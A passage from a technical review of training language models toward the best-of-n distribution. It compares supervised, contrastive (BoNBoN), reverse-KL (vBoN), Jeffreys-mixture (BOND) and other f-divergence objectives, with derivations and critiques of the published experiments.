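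The supervised term also fixes a weakness unrelated to the minimiser. The contrastive term depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so its loss can reach zero while both responses become less likely. If training lowers the log-probability of the best response by 5 nats and that of the worst by 23.15, the gap is 18.15 and the loss on that pair is zero. With unlimited data this couldn't happen for every pair, because the policy's probabilities have to sum to 1. But the stored responses are a tiny share of what the model could write, so training can lower all of their probabilities and move the probability to text that isn't in the data. Gui and colleagues found that the probability tended to move to very long responses.

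The supervised loss rises whenever the best response becomes less probable. The contrastive term does not change when the log-probabilities of the best and worst responses fall by the same amount, so even a small weight on the supervised loss can push them back up.

### Experiments on dialogue and summarisation

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on single-turn dialogue, with prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and on summarizing posts from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. They used the same reference models and reward model as in their supervised runs.

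The baselines were DPO and IPO, each at several regularisation strengths. Gui and colleagues trained them on the best and worst of eight samples, and separately on the datasets' original response pairs, relabelled with the same reward model. For BoNBoN they varied n from 2 to 8. They measured side effects by estimated KL divergence from the reference model and by average response length. Length was more useful, because the KL estimates did not reflect large, obvious changes in length.

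On both tasks, BoNBoN had a much better trade-off between win rate and side effects than any baseline. DPO and IPO reached similar win rates only at settings that changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. Most of these results appear as plots without exact figures.

The dialogue examples include replies from three models with win rates of about 85%, one trained with BoNBoN at n = 8 and the other two with DPO and IPO on the original pairs. When asked to list dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in 7 words, the DPO model in 29 and the IPO model in 55. But when asked about Valentine's Day pranks, the BoNBoN model wrote a full paragraph, while the reference model replied with a one-sentence question.

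Staying close to the reference model can also preserve its faults. The reference model defended a flat Earth when asked whether the world is flat or round. The BoNBoN model's response first called the world "flat to a great extent", then added that scientists no longer accept this. Response length and KL divergence don't reveal such errors.

The best-and-worst data give the cleanest comparison of losses, because the IPO loss at λ = 0.0275 is identical to BoNBoN's contrastive term at n = 8, so that run lacks only the supervised term. The supervised loss alone gave only a marginal gain, while the contrastive loss was much more data efficient but lengthened the responses. Combining the two worked better than either alone, at every regularisation strength that Gui and colleagues tried for IPO. This is good evidence that the supervised term limits the increase in response length.

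It is less clear why the contrastive term learns so much faster, but the size of its target is a more likely reason than lower noise. The contrastive term keeps pushing the best and worst responses apart until the gap is about 18 nats, while the supervised term has 1.2 nats to learn. The improvement in noise is modest. By the earlier noise bound, supervised training at n = 8 needs at least d/3.3 winners before the signal matches the noise, and the same calculation for the difference between a best and a worst response gives d/4.3 pairs. In the mental health chatbot experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates also did far better than supervised training.

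Gui and colleagues say BoNBoN needs almost no tuning. To test this, they tried values of λ five times smaller and five times larger than the derived one, which changes the target gap from 18 nats to 91 and 3.6 nats, respectively. The alternatives had either a substantially lower win rate or a substantially larger change in length. The derived λ is evidently reasonable, but a test this coarse can't show that it is the best choice or that it makes the policy match best-of-n.

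The win rate of about 85% doesn't settle that either, because it lies between 89% for best-of-8 and 81% for the contrastive minimiser, and policies with very different distributions can have the same win rate. A direct test would be to estimate the quantile of each response the trained model generates and plot a histogram. About 34% of the responses should be in the top twentieth if the policy matches best-of-8, but only about 15% if it matches the contrastive minimiser.

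Gui and colleagues also suggest that online methods, which draw new samples during training, may have less of an advantage than they appear to, since BoNBoN does well with a fixed dataset. They left the comparison with online methods to future work, and their baselines did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that Amini and colleagues use to minimise reverse KL.

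## Reverse KL: reinforcement learning with a log-quantile reward

Minimising reverse KL is a form of reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses during training, and each receives a reward that depends on its rank among reference responses to the same prompt. Amini and colleagues train on reverse KL alone, while Sessa and colleagues add its gradient to that of forward KL.

### From the divergence to a reward

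Reverse KL is the average of log π(y) − log π_BoN(y) over the policy's samples. Inserting the continuous approximation, log π_BoN(y) = log π_ref(y) + (n−1) · log u(y) + log n, gives

KL(π || π_BoN) = KL(π || π_ref) − (n−1) · E[log u(y)] − log n

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect where the minimum lies. Dividing the rest by n − 1 and reversing the sign turns the problem into maximising

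E[log u(y)] − λ · KL(π || π_ref), with λ = 1/(n−1)

This is the RLHF objective with the log-quantile in place of the reward model's score.

When responses are discrete, the exact reward has a second term, equal to 1/(n − 1) times the logarithm of the bracketed sum in the best-of-n formula. This term lies between 0 and log n/(n − 1), so it is at most 0.30 at n = 8. Sessa and colleagues found that it made little difference and left it out. But it matters when single responses have a large share of the probability. In the example with three responses and n = 4, leaving it out changes the optimum from 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59 to 0.15, 0.37 and 0.48.

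The gradient needs some care, because changing the policy also changes which responses it generates. Differentiating the average produces two parts. One is the average of ∇ log π(y), which is zero for samples from the policy. The other is

∇KL(π || π_BoN) = E[(log π(y) − log π_BoN(y)) · ∇ log π(y)]

Substituting the target again gives

∇KL(π || π_BoN) = −(n−1) · E[(log u(y) − λ · (log π(y) − log π_ref(y))) · ∇ log π(y)]

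The constant log n drops out because it multiplies an average of zero. Apart from the factor n − 1, descending this gradient is the same as running REINFORCE on the RLHF objective with log u as the reward. (One intermediate line in the appendix of Sessa and colleagues divides the reward by n − 1 where it should multiply, but their final formula is correct.)

At the start of training the policy equals π_ref, and log u averages −1. Developers usually subtract the average reward, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. A response's weight in the first update is then proportional to log u + 1, which is +1 for the best response, +0.31 for the median, −1.3 at the tenth percentile and −3.6 at the first. The update therefore favours responses above the 37th percentile and pushes hardest against the worst ones. Supervised training on best-of-8 winners has the same target but concentrates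 on the top of the ranking, since 57% of its samples come from the top tenth.

In reverse KL, a sample's weight is log π(y) − log π_BoN(y), which is zero for every response if the policy matches the target exactly. The gradient then has no noise, provided the developer knows u. The supervised gradient stays noisy however good the policy is, because it gives every winner a weight of 1.

### The best-of-n policy as a Bayesian posterior

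One can rewrite any KL-regularised reinforcement learning objective as a distance from a target distribution. For a reward r,

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π || π_ref) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π || π*)

where π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)/Z is the ideal RLHF policy and Z, its normalising constant, is the average of exp(r/λ) over reference responses. Maximising the objective therefore means minimising reverse KL to this reweighted reference policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* uses essentially this step to prove that π* is the unique optimum.

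Statisticians call this kind of fitting variational inference. They use it to approximate a target distribution that is hard to sample from, typically a Bayesian posterior. They choose a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and find the member with the lowest reverse KL to the target. Here the family is the set of distributions the language model can represent.

In the Bayesian interpretation, the best-of-n distribution is the posterior after observing that a response ranks highest. Suppose we draw a response y from π_ref, then n − 1 others from the same distribution. The probability that no other response outranks y is u(y)^(n−1), which equals exp(r/λ) for r = log u and λ = 1/(n−1). The prior is π_ref, the evidence is that y ranks highest, and the posterior is π_BoN. The normalizing constant Z is the probability that a randomly drawn response ranks highest, which is 1/n because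 all n responses have the same chance.

Knowing Z gives the maximum of the objective, −(log n)/(n − 1), which is −0.297 at n = 8. The shortfall from this maximum during training, multiplied by n − 1, is the reverse KL between the policy and the target. For example, if the average log u is −0.2 and the policy is 1 nat from π_ref, the objective is −0.343. The shortfall is 0.046, and multiplying it by 7 gives a reverse KL of 0.32 nats. In practice, the accuracy of this figure depends on the estimates of u.

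Z is usually impractical to compute with raw reward scores. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that if the scores follow a standard normal distribution and λ is 0.1, a usable estimate of Z takes about 10^40 samples, because rare high scores dominate the average. Their method, QRPO, uses the quantile u as the reward, which gives Z an exact formula. QRPO can then fit the optimal policy by squared-error regression, one stored response at a time. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

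Matrenok and colleagues point out that Z stays tractable under further transformations of u. With log u, their regression would fit log π(y) − log π_ref(y) to log n + (n−1) · log u(y). A developer could therefore train toward the best-of-n policy on stored responses, without reinforcement learning. The LeetCode result doesn't show how well this would work, because the targets for low-ranked responses would be large negative numbers that depend on quantiles that are hard to estimate.

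### Raw scores, quantiles and log-quantiles

Ordinary RLHF has the same form with the raw score as r, so its optimum differs from the best-of-n policy only because scores and log-quantiles space the responses differently. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* found the two policies nearly equivalent for long texts, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that this near-equivalence requires bounded rewards and some regularity conditions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives a formula for the divergence per token between the two policies for models with memory, in which a token can depend on earlier ones. Under this formula, the divergence per token is zero in the limit of long texts when both policies have the same KL budget.

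These limits have little bearing on the values of n that people use, because they require n to grow exponentially with the length of the text. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response would require an n of about 22,000.

The reward can also be the quantile itself, without the logarithm. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this the calibrated reward and shows that it leads to the policy with the best win rate for a given λ, while its logarithm leads to best-of-n distillation. Gui and colleagues had derived the same win-rate-optimal policy, π_ref · exp(c·u).

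The table below compares the optimal policies for the three rewards, with λ chosen so that each policy has the same KL divergence from π_ref as best-of-8, 1.20 nats. The last column assumes normally distributed reference scores and measures λ in standard deviations of the score.

| | Reward log u (best-of-8) | Reward u | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.644 |
| Win rate | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.864 |
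| Responses from the reference's worst tenth | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 430 |
| Responses below the reference median | 0.4% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Responses from the reference's top thousandth | 0.8% | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The difference in the worst tenth arises because the logarithm is concave. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises log u by 2.3, while moving it from the 90th to the 99th raises it by less than 0.1. When responses are sampled from the untrained reference model, the worst tenth account for a third of the average penalty and the better half for only 15%. Sessa and colleagues describe the reward as encouraging the model to avoid bad responses more than to produce good ones.

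The ideal policy for log u has a win rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than the ideal policy for u, so whether to prefer log u depends on how much a developer cares about rare bad responses. Balashankar and colleagues trained on the calibrated reward itself and reported win rates that matched or exceeded those of earlier methods, including best-of-n distillation. The 0.1-point difference is too small to explain a visible gain, so any such gain presumably came from how they estimated the quantiles and ran the training.

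It is easy to omit the logarithm when implementing this reward. Sessa and colleagues once print the reward as the estimated quantile alone, although they use its logarithm elsewhere. With λ left at 1/7, training on the quantile alone would move the policy towards π_ref · exp(7u), which is 0.95 nats from the reference and has a win rate of 0.858.

### Insensitivity to the scale of the reward

Doubling every score in ordinary RLHF has the same effect as halving λ, but it leaves log u unchanged because log u depends only on how responses rank. A response that outscores everything in the reference distribution gets a reward of 0, however high its score. Amini and colleagues expect this to make training less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the reward, which often causes trouble in reinforcement learning.

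The log u reward ignores how much better one response is than another. On one prompt, the reference responses might range from dangerous to excellent, and on another they might be equally good apart from noise in the reward model. The quantiles are uniform in both cases, so the target is 1.20 nats from the reference on both prompts at n = 8. Ordinary RLHF would change the policy more on the prompt with the wider range of scores. The training method inherits this weakness from best-of-n sampling, and as a result some of the policy's drift from the reference reflects differences that don't matter.

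Sessa and colleagues conjecture that rank invariance and concavity make log u more robust to reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good. The last row of the table gives this conjecture some support. The best-of-8 policy makes no response more than eight times as likely as under π_ref, whereas the raw-score optimum makes the top thousandth of responses 62 times as likely on average. If the highest scores are often errors, this cap limits the damage. Balashankar and colleagues found that calibrating the reward reduced reward hacking in their experiments, but they didn't test the logarithm.

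The protection is limited, since a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model still ranks first and earns the maximum reward. It also weakens as n grows, because the cap is n. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that too large an n eventually leads to over-optimisation of the reward.

### n as the regularisation setting

Since λ = 1/(n−1), choosing n sets the strength of the KL penalty. λ is 1 at n = 2, 0.14 at n = 8 and 0.01 at n = 100. As n approaches 1, the penalty dominates and the optimal policy approaches π_ref. As n increases, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-ranked response. The formula also works for non-integer n, so a developer who finds best-of-2 too aggressive can train towards "best-of-1.5" with λ = 2.

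This setting is easier to interpret than λ in ordinary RLHF, where the right value depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward model. If training succeeds, each n gives the same win rate and drift for any reward model.

Raising n doesn't increase the number of responses that training requires, because n appears only as a multiplier in the reward. Each update samples one response per prompt from the policy, while supervised training needs n reference responses for each winner.

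The saving is smaller than this suggests, because the developer also needs reference responses to estimate u. Amini and colleagues used 200 per prompt, which is a million film reviews for 5,000 prompts. Finding only the best-of-8 winners for those prompts would take 40,000. Reverse KL therefore reduces sampling before training mainly when n is large or when the developer wants to try several values of n, since the same 200 scores per prompt can be used for every n.

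During training itself, the policy gradient needs fewer generations than supervised training, at least at first. The earlier noise bound implies that supervised training at n = 8 needs about d/3.3 winners, where d is the number of directions in which the gradients vary. Each winner takes eight generations, so this is about 2.4d generations. Under the same assumptions, the initial reverse KL gradient needs about d policy samples, or d generations.

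### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues named their method variational best-of-n, or vBoN. They maximise −KL(π || π_BoN), and instead of the continuous approximation they start from the exact probability of each response. Writing F(y) for the strict quantile, which appeared earlier as u⁻(y), their objective is

E[log Σ C(n,i) · F(y)^(n−i) · π_ref(y)^i] + H(π)

The sum runs over i from 1 to n, C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n draws, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y). Each term is the probability that exactly i draws produce y and all the others rank lower. By the binomial theorem, the terms add up to u(y)^n − u⁻(y)^n, the formula given at the start. In reinforcement learning terms, each response's reward is its log-probability under best-of-n, and the objective adds a bonus for entropy. The bonus doesn't guarantee variety, and Sessa and colleagues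 warn that reverse KL can lead to entropy collapse.

Keeping only the term for i = 1 gives a simpler lower bound:

L = (n−1) · E[log F(y)] − KL(π || π_ref)

The i = 1 term is n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y), and the proof also discards the factor n. Keeping that factor would raise the bound by log n, or 4.6 nats at n = 100, but would not affect training because log n is constant. When each response has low probability under π_ref, the terms with i above 1 are negligible, so L plus log n almost equals the exact objective. This would explain why Amini and colleagues got very similar models from L and the exact objective in the film-review task.

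The bound is much less accurate for short answers. In the three-response example, the worst response has F = 0, so log F is minus infinity. The policy that maximises L therefore gives that response probability 0 and the other two 0.27 and 0.73. Under the exact objective, the term for i = n keeps the worst response's target probability at 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

Amini and colleagues train the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each batch of samples can move the policy. Before training, they draw reference responses for each prompt and store their scores. At each step, the policy writes one response per prompt and the reward model scores it. The share of the prompt's stored scores below that score is the estimate of F. The lookup takes so little time that the training loop takes as long as ordinary PPO.

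### Film reviews with GPT-2

Amini and colleagues also used the film-review task, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, to compare vBoN with other methods. They trained vBoN and BoNBoN at 11 values of n from 1 to 512, with three random seeds each. They trained DPO at 11 regularisation strengths with three seeds each, and PPO on the raw classifier score at 16 strengths with two seeds each. They evaluated the resulting 32 or 33 models per method on 512 new openings and recorded each model's win rate, average reward and KL divergence from the reference.

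They summarised the results by pooling the trained models and finding the Pareto fronts. A model is on the win-rate front, for example, if no other model has both a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence.

| | Share of the win-rate front | Share of the reward front |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw score | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

This count excludes best-of-n sampling. Its curve on the win-rate plot comes from the continuous formulas for win rate and drift, not from measurements.

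The difference between the two columns makes sense for PPO. Many reviews score close to 1, and a review at 0.99 beats one at 0.98 even though their raw scores barely differ. Training on the raw score therefore helps the average reward more than the win rate. It is more surprising that vBoN also accounts for half of the reward front, because the log-quantile reward depends only on rank.

The share of Pareto points counts models regardless of margin, so a model that wins by a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as one that wins by ten. It is also hard to tell from the rounded percentages how few models are involved. The smallest front that fits the win-rate percentages has 24 models, of which vBoN would have 12, DPO 10, and PPO and BoNBoN one each, so vBoN would lead DPO by only two models. The smallest front that fits the reward percentages has 30 models, with 15 for vBoN, 10 for PPO,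 3 for DPO and 2 for BoNBoN. vBoN's lead over DPO is therefore much more convincing in average reward than in win rate.

The count is also subject to chance. With 512 test prompts, a measured win rate near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which can change which of two neighbouring models is on the front. A method can also place more models on the front by covering KL values that the other methods' settings miss. The model with the lowest KL divergence is on the front by definition, even if it has learned nothing, and the vBoN runs include n = 1, for which the objective keeps the policy at π_ref.

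The shares show that vBoN was often among the best choices in this task across a wide range of settings. They don't show how large its advantage was or at which levels of drift it occurred. A more informative summary would give each method's win rate at a few fixed KL values, with an interval across seeds.

BoNBoN's poor performance contrasts with the results of Gui and colleagues, who found that it clearly beat DPO. The difference may be due to the range of n. Gui and colleagues used values up to 8, where the contrastive term has a target gap of 18 nats, but the same formula gives about 3,500 nats at n = 512. When the samples are short reviews, training could approach such a gap only by driving the probability of the worst sample to practically zero, with unpredictable effects on everything else. The log-quantile reward has no comparable target for individual pairs.

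Amini and colleagues suggest that DPO had a slight data advantage because it trained on six generations per prompt, while the other methods trained on one or two. This comparison omits the 200 reference responses per prompt used to estimate vBoN's quantiles. If those are counted, vBoN had far more information about the reward, although it used only the responses' scores.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

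The second experiment used a larger reference policy, Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model of the same size provided the training signal, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model that was not used in training scored the results. Using a separate judge helps guard against a policy that has only learned the quirks of its reward model, but the judge and the reward model are both Pythia models and may share some errors.

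Amini and colleagues trained only on posts from two relationship forums. They tested on those forums and on others, and mostly found no significant difference between results on the training forums and results on the others.

They compared the methods at four sampling temperatures, from 0.25 to 1, with three seeds each. At temperature 1 the model samples from π itself, and at lower temperatures it favours likely tokens more strongly. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at every temperature. vBoN did significantly better than PPO on the raw score at 0.25 and 0.5, but the two had similar win rates at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the lower temperatures. At the higher ones, their average rewards fell close to or below the reference model's.

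This pattern counts somewhat against the idea that vBoN matches the best-of-n distribution. The theory concerns samples from π at temperature 1, where vBoN had no clear advantage over ordinary PPO. This may be partly because the listed settings include a sampling temperature of 0.7. If that applied during training, the reverse KL was averaged over a sharper distribution than π. Low temperatures may matter more to users, because many applications use them, but a good result at 0.25 mainly shows that the most likely summaries improved.

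The printed examples illustrate the differences between the methods, but single summaries vary too much to rank them. For one post about a couple stuck in a routine, with summaries sampled at temperature 0.5, the judge gave the reference model 3.08, PPO 4.59, vBoN 6.79 and best-of-100 9.18. At temperature 0.25, the reference model's summary of the same post scored higher than PPO's, 5.83 to 4.88.

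Amini and colleagues also replaced the estimated log-quantiles with a smooth curve, fitting log F as −a · exp(−b·r), where r is the raw score. This assumes that reference scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. Without the fit, every summary that beats all 200 reference samples has an estimated log F of 0, so improving it further doesn't raise the reward. But the fitted curve makes the reward depend on the raw scores, so it is no longer strictly invariant to their scale and shape. If the scores don't follow a Gumbel distribution, the policy trains towards something other than the best-of-100 distribution.

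The largest uncertainty is whether the comparison with PPO was fair. Amini and colleagues set n = 100 for vBoN and called λ = 0.05 the equivalent setting for PPO. But by their conversion, n = 1/λ + 1, a λ of 0.05 corresponds to n = 21, and n = 100 requires a λ of about 0.01. The difference is considerable, since best-of-21 is 2.09 nats from the reference and best-of-100 is 3.62. Their list of settings gives λ = 0.05 for both methods, so the vBoN run may also have effectively used n = 21.

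Even the correct conversion wouldn't make the two methods comparable, because it holds only when both use log u as the reward, and the PPO baseline used the raw score. With raw scores, how far PPO can move from the reference at a given λ depends on the spread of the scores. The results for this task include win rates and average rewards but not KL divergences, so vBoN may have scored higher at low temperatures because it moved further from the reference. Training PPO at several values of λ and comparing models with equal KL divergence, as in the film-review experiment, would separate the effect of the log-quantile reward from that of weaker regularisation.

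## The Jeffreys mixture of forward and reverse KL

Supervised training on the winners and reinforcement learning with a log-quantile reward both move the policy towards the best-of-n distribution, so a developer can combine them by adding their losses. The weighted sum is the generalised Jeffreys divergence:

J_β = (1 − β) · KL(π_BoN || π) + β · KL(π || π_BoN)

The mixing weight β ranges from 0, which leaves only the supervised loss, to 1, which leaves only the reinforcement learning loss. Sessa and colleagues chose this mixed objective for BOND.

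When the mixture J_β is low, both divergences are low, because forward KL is at most J_β/(1 − β) and reverse KL is at most J_β/β. A low value of one divergence alone does not bound the other. For example, the earlier policy that gave a tenth of its probability to a response the target never produces had a forward KL of only 0.105 nats but an infinite reverse KL.

At β = 0.5, the mixture is half the sum over responses of (π_BoN − π) · log(π_BoN/π). The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and a small total limits how often large errors can occur. If the mixture is 0.05 nats, fewer than 5% of best-of-n samples can be responses that the policy produces less than a tenth as often as best-of-n does. *Jeffreys Flow* (2026), a paper on simulating physical systems, also derives a bound on probability ratios from the Jeffreys divergence.

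### One form for both gradients

The two gradients are hard to compare directly because one averages over winners and the other over the policy's own responses. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) puts them in a common form. Both KL directions are f-divergences, which compare two distributions using the ratio of their probabilities. The gradient of any f-divergence is a policy gradient that weights each sampled response by a function of that ratio alone.

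Let ρ(y) = π_BoN(y)/π(y). It is above 1 if the policy produces y too rarely and below 1 if it produces y too often. Training then raises log π(y) in proportion to

- ρ(y) for forward KL
- log ρ(y) for reverse KL

The forward weight is an importance weight, so averaging over the policy's samples with weight ρ gives the same expected gradient as averaging over winners with weight 1.

Subtracting the mean makes the weights easier to compare. At the start of training π = π_ref, and under the continuous approximation ρ = n·u^(n−1). The mean of ρ is 1 and the mean of log u is −1, so the weights become

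- forward KL: n·u^(n−1) − 1
- reverse KL: (n−1) · (log u + 1)

For n = 8 they are:

| Quantile u of the response | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.00 | −25.24 | −13.12 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | −9.12 | −5.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | 2.15 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 2.83 | 6.26 | 4.54 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Forward KL raises only responses above u ≈ 0.74, roughly the best quarter. It lowers all others by nearly the same amount, whether they are mediocre or terrible. Reverse KL raises every response above u = 1/e ≈ 0.37, and it gives mediocre responses much higher weights than terrible ones. Both give the best response a weight of n − 1.

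The equal mixture raises the probability of responses above u ≈ 0.42, which is much closer to the reverse KL threshold than to the forward one, because the reverse weights are larger. Over reference responses at n = 8, the reverse weights have a standard deviation of 7 and the forward weights have one of 1.8. The ratio of the reverse standard deviation to the forward one is √(2n−1), which is 1.7 at n = 2 and 5.6 at n = 16. With a fixed β, the early updates therefore become more like reverse KL as n grows.

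This also makes it easy to train with an unintended β. An ordinary RLHF implementation with reward log u and λ = 1/(n−1) leaves out the factor n − 1 in the reverse KL gradient. Adding that loss to the supervised loss in equal parts gives β = 1/n, or 0.125 at n = 8. Averaging only the supervised loss over tokens, a common default, raises β instead. With 100-token responses, it turns an intended β of 0.5 into 0.99.

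### What mixing changes later in training

When the policy is close to the target, ρ is close to 1, so log ρ is almost equal to ρ − 1. The forward and reverse gradients therefore agree, and β stops affecting the average update. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove this for all f-divergences when a student model starts close to its teacher and can reproduce it. They conclude that the choice of divergence affects training only when the two distributions differ significantly. With best-of-8, the policy and target do differ significantly at the start, because ρ ranges from 0 to 8.

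The directions disagree most about responses the policy has almost stopped producing. Suppose that each response had its own adjustable score, as each token does in the last layer of a language model. The average push on a response's score would be its probability under the policy times its centred weight:

- forward KL: π_BoN(y) − π(y)
- reverse KL: π(y) · [log ρ(y) + KL(π || π_BoN)]

As π(y) approaches zero, the forward push approaches π_BoN(y), but the reverse push approaches zero because log ρ grows too slowly to make up for how rarely the policy samples the response.

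In an earlier example, the policy gave the worst of three responses a probability of one in a million instead of the target 0.0625. Forward KL pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.0625, more than 5,000 times the reverse KL push of about 0.00001. Reverse KL alone would therefore take a very long time to bring the response back, but the equal mixture keeps half of the forward push. Most developers wouldn't mind losing the worst response, but the same calculation applies to a good response that has become this rare.

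A similar problem occurs in distillation, where a teacher model scores each token that a student writes. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that lowering the probability of a token the teacher disfavours doesn't identify a good replacement. The update raises the student's scores for the other tokens in proportion to their current probability, so a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes gains very little. Several methods in the survey therefore add forward guidance from the teacher. For example, DistiLLM-2 applies forward matching to the teacher's responses and reverse matching to the student's. The Jeffreys mixture does the same, with best-of-n winners in place of the teacher's responses.

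Forward KL has the opposite weakness, as it penalises the worst responses no more than other poor ones. A response that the target never produces has ρ = 0, so its centred forward weight is −1, the same as for any other poor response. Under reverse KL, the weight falls without limit as ρ approaches zero. The reverse half of the mixture therefore penalises bad responses strongly, and the policy keeps sampling them for as long as it gives them meaningful probability.

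When a model can't match the target, β affects which approximation is better. In the earlier comparison of two imperfect policies, policy A nearly dropped the worst response and policy B produced it too often. With equal weight on forward and reverse KL, the mixture is 0.087 nats for A and 0.082 for B, so B is slightly better. A becomes the better fit once β exceeds about 0.60.

### Jensen–Shannon and other divergences

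The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar name and also combines two KL terms, but it behaves differently. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (π_BoN + π)/2:

JS = ½ · KL(π_BoN || m) + ½ · KL(π || m)

Because m includes half of each distribution, neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore at most log 2, while the Jeffreys mixture has no upper limit. For the policy that cut the worst response's probability to one in a million, the equal Jeffreys mixture is 0.35 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.022. If the policy gave that response zero probability, the mixture would become infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence would barely change.

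In the common form, Go and colleagues give Jensen–Shannon the weight log((1 + ρ)/2). For best-of-8 at the start of training, the centred weights are −0.44 at u = 0.1, −0.38 at u = 0.5 and 1.14 at u = 0.9. Jensen–Shannon raises the probability of responses above u ≈ 0.68. At this stage it is therefore closer to forward KL than to a compromise between the two directions, and it barely distinguishes mediocre responses from terrible ones.

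A developer could train towards the best-of-n distribution with Jensen–Shannon, or any other f-divergence, by sampling from the policy and computing ρ for each response. This requires the quantile u and the probabilities under π and π_ref, all of which reverse KL already uses. It also requires the target's normalising constant, which Go and colleagues had to estimate from samples but which is known for best-of-n in the continuous approximation.

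Other f-divergences, such as Jensen–Shannon and total variation, are more sensitive to errors in ρ than forward and reverse KL. If every ρ for a prompt is too large by the same factor, log ρ shifts by a constant, which doesn't affect the expected reverse KL gradient. Forward KL weights all grow by that factor, which only changes the step size. With Jensen–Shannon, the error changes the relative weights of the responses. Total variation uses only two weights, one for ρ above 1 and one for ρ below 1. Near the target, small errors can switch a response from one weight to the other, and Go and colleagues saw noisy training with total variation when the initial model was already close to its target.

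Their sentiment experiment is the closest available comparison of these divergences on a target like best-of-n. They trained GPT-2 to match a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) · φ(y)^10, where φ(y) is a classifier's probability that the text y is positive. This is the best-of-11 formula with φ in place of the quantile.

Training on reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment score, but it failed to reduce forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon. Training on any of those three reduced all four measures, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. Go and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon as a reasonable default, but they didn't test the Jeffreys mixture, so their experiment can't show which of the two is better. The results support the concern that training on reverse KL alone can leave the policy far from the target by other measures.

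### The combined loss in BOND

BOND applies the Jeffreys mixture during online training. The update for each prompt uses one best-of-n winner and one response y from the current policy, and it follows the sum of two terms:

- (1 − β) · ∇ log π(winner)
- β · (n−1) · [log û(y) − λ · (log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) − b] · ∇ log π(y)

Here û is the estimated quantile, λ is 1/(n−1), and b is a baseline. Sessa and colleagues set b to the average return of the other generations in the batch.

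Both terms can use the same reference responses. If a developer already generates 16 of them to estimate quantiles, the winners for n = 8 are among them, so adding the supervised term requires no further generation, only a gradient computation. Adding reverse KL to a supervised run takes more computation because the developer must generate and score policy responses throughout training.

In both the preprint and the 2025 ICLR version, Sessa and colleagues write the reward once without its logarithm, but as log û elsewhere. The omission is probably a misprint, though only the code could confirm that.

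If the runs did omit the logarithm, the published curves might not show it. At n = 8, reverse KL training without the logarithm would lead to a policy with a reverse KL of 0.08 nats from best-of-8 and a forward KL of 0.035 nats, so it would look like a good match by either measure.

### The summarisation experiment

Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The reference policy was a T5 model already fine-tuned with supervision. The reward model, also a T5, checked whether the summary follows from the article (entailment).

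They trained with every combination of β = 0, 0.5 and 1 and n = 4, 8 and 16. During training, they estimated each quantile from 16 reference samples per prompt. Every 500 steps, they used 32 samples to measure the forward and reverse KL between the policy and the best-of-n distribution, and recorded the average log-quantile of the policy's responses.

| β | Training loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward KL | Lower average log-quantile than the other two |
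| 0.5 | Equal mixture | Low forward KL and low reverse KL; log-quantile similar to β = 1 |
| 1 | Reverse KL | High log-quantile, but didn't keep both divergences low |

At all three values of n, the equal mixture reportedly kept both forward and reverse KL low, which neither of the other losses did.

The log-quantiles at β = 0.5 and β = 1 are similar, as expected from the weights. At the start of training with n = 8, the reverse weights vary almost four times as much as the forward weights, so they account for most of the early improvement in an equal mixture.

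But a higher log-quantile doesn't always mean a better match. At n = 8, the target's average log-quantile is −0.125, so a policy with a higher average would have overshot it. The two divergences are therefore better evidence for the mixture than the log-quantile is.

The experiment covers only one task and one reward model. The results are curves without a table of final values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The experiment also doesn't measure diversity directly, for example by comparing several summaries of the same article. A low forward KL is indirect evidence that the policy hasn't dropped common kinds of response, but an estimate from a limited number of winners can miss rare ones.

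### How the mixture can match forward KL on its own measure

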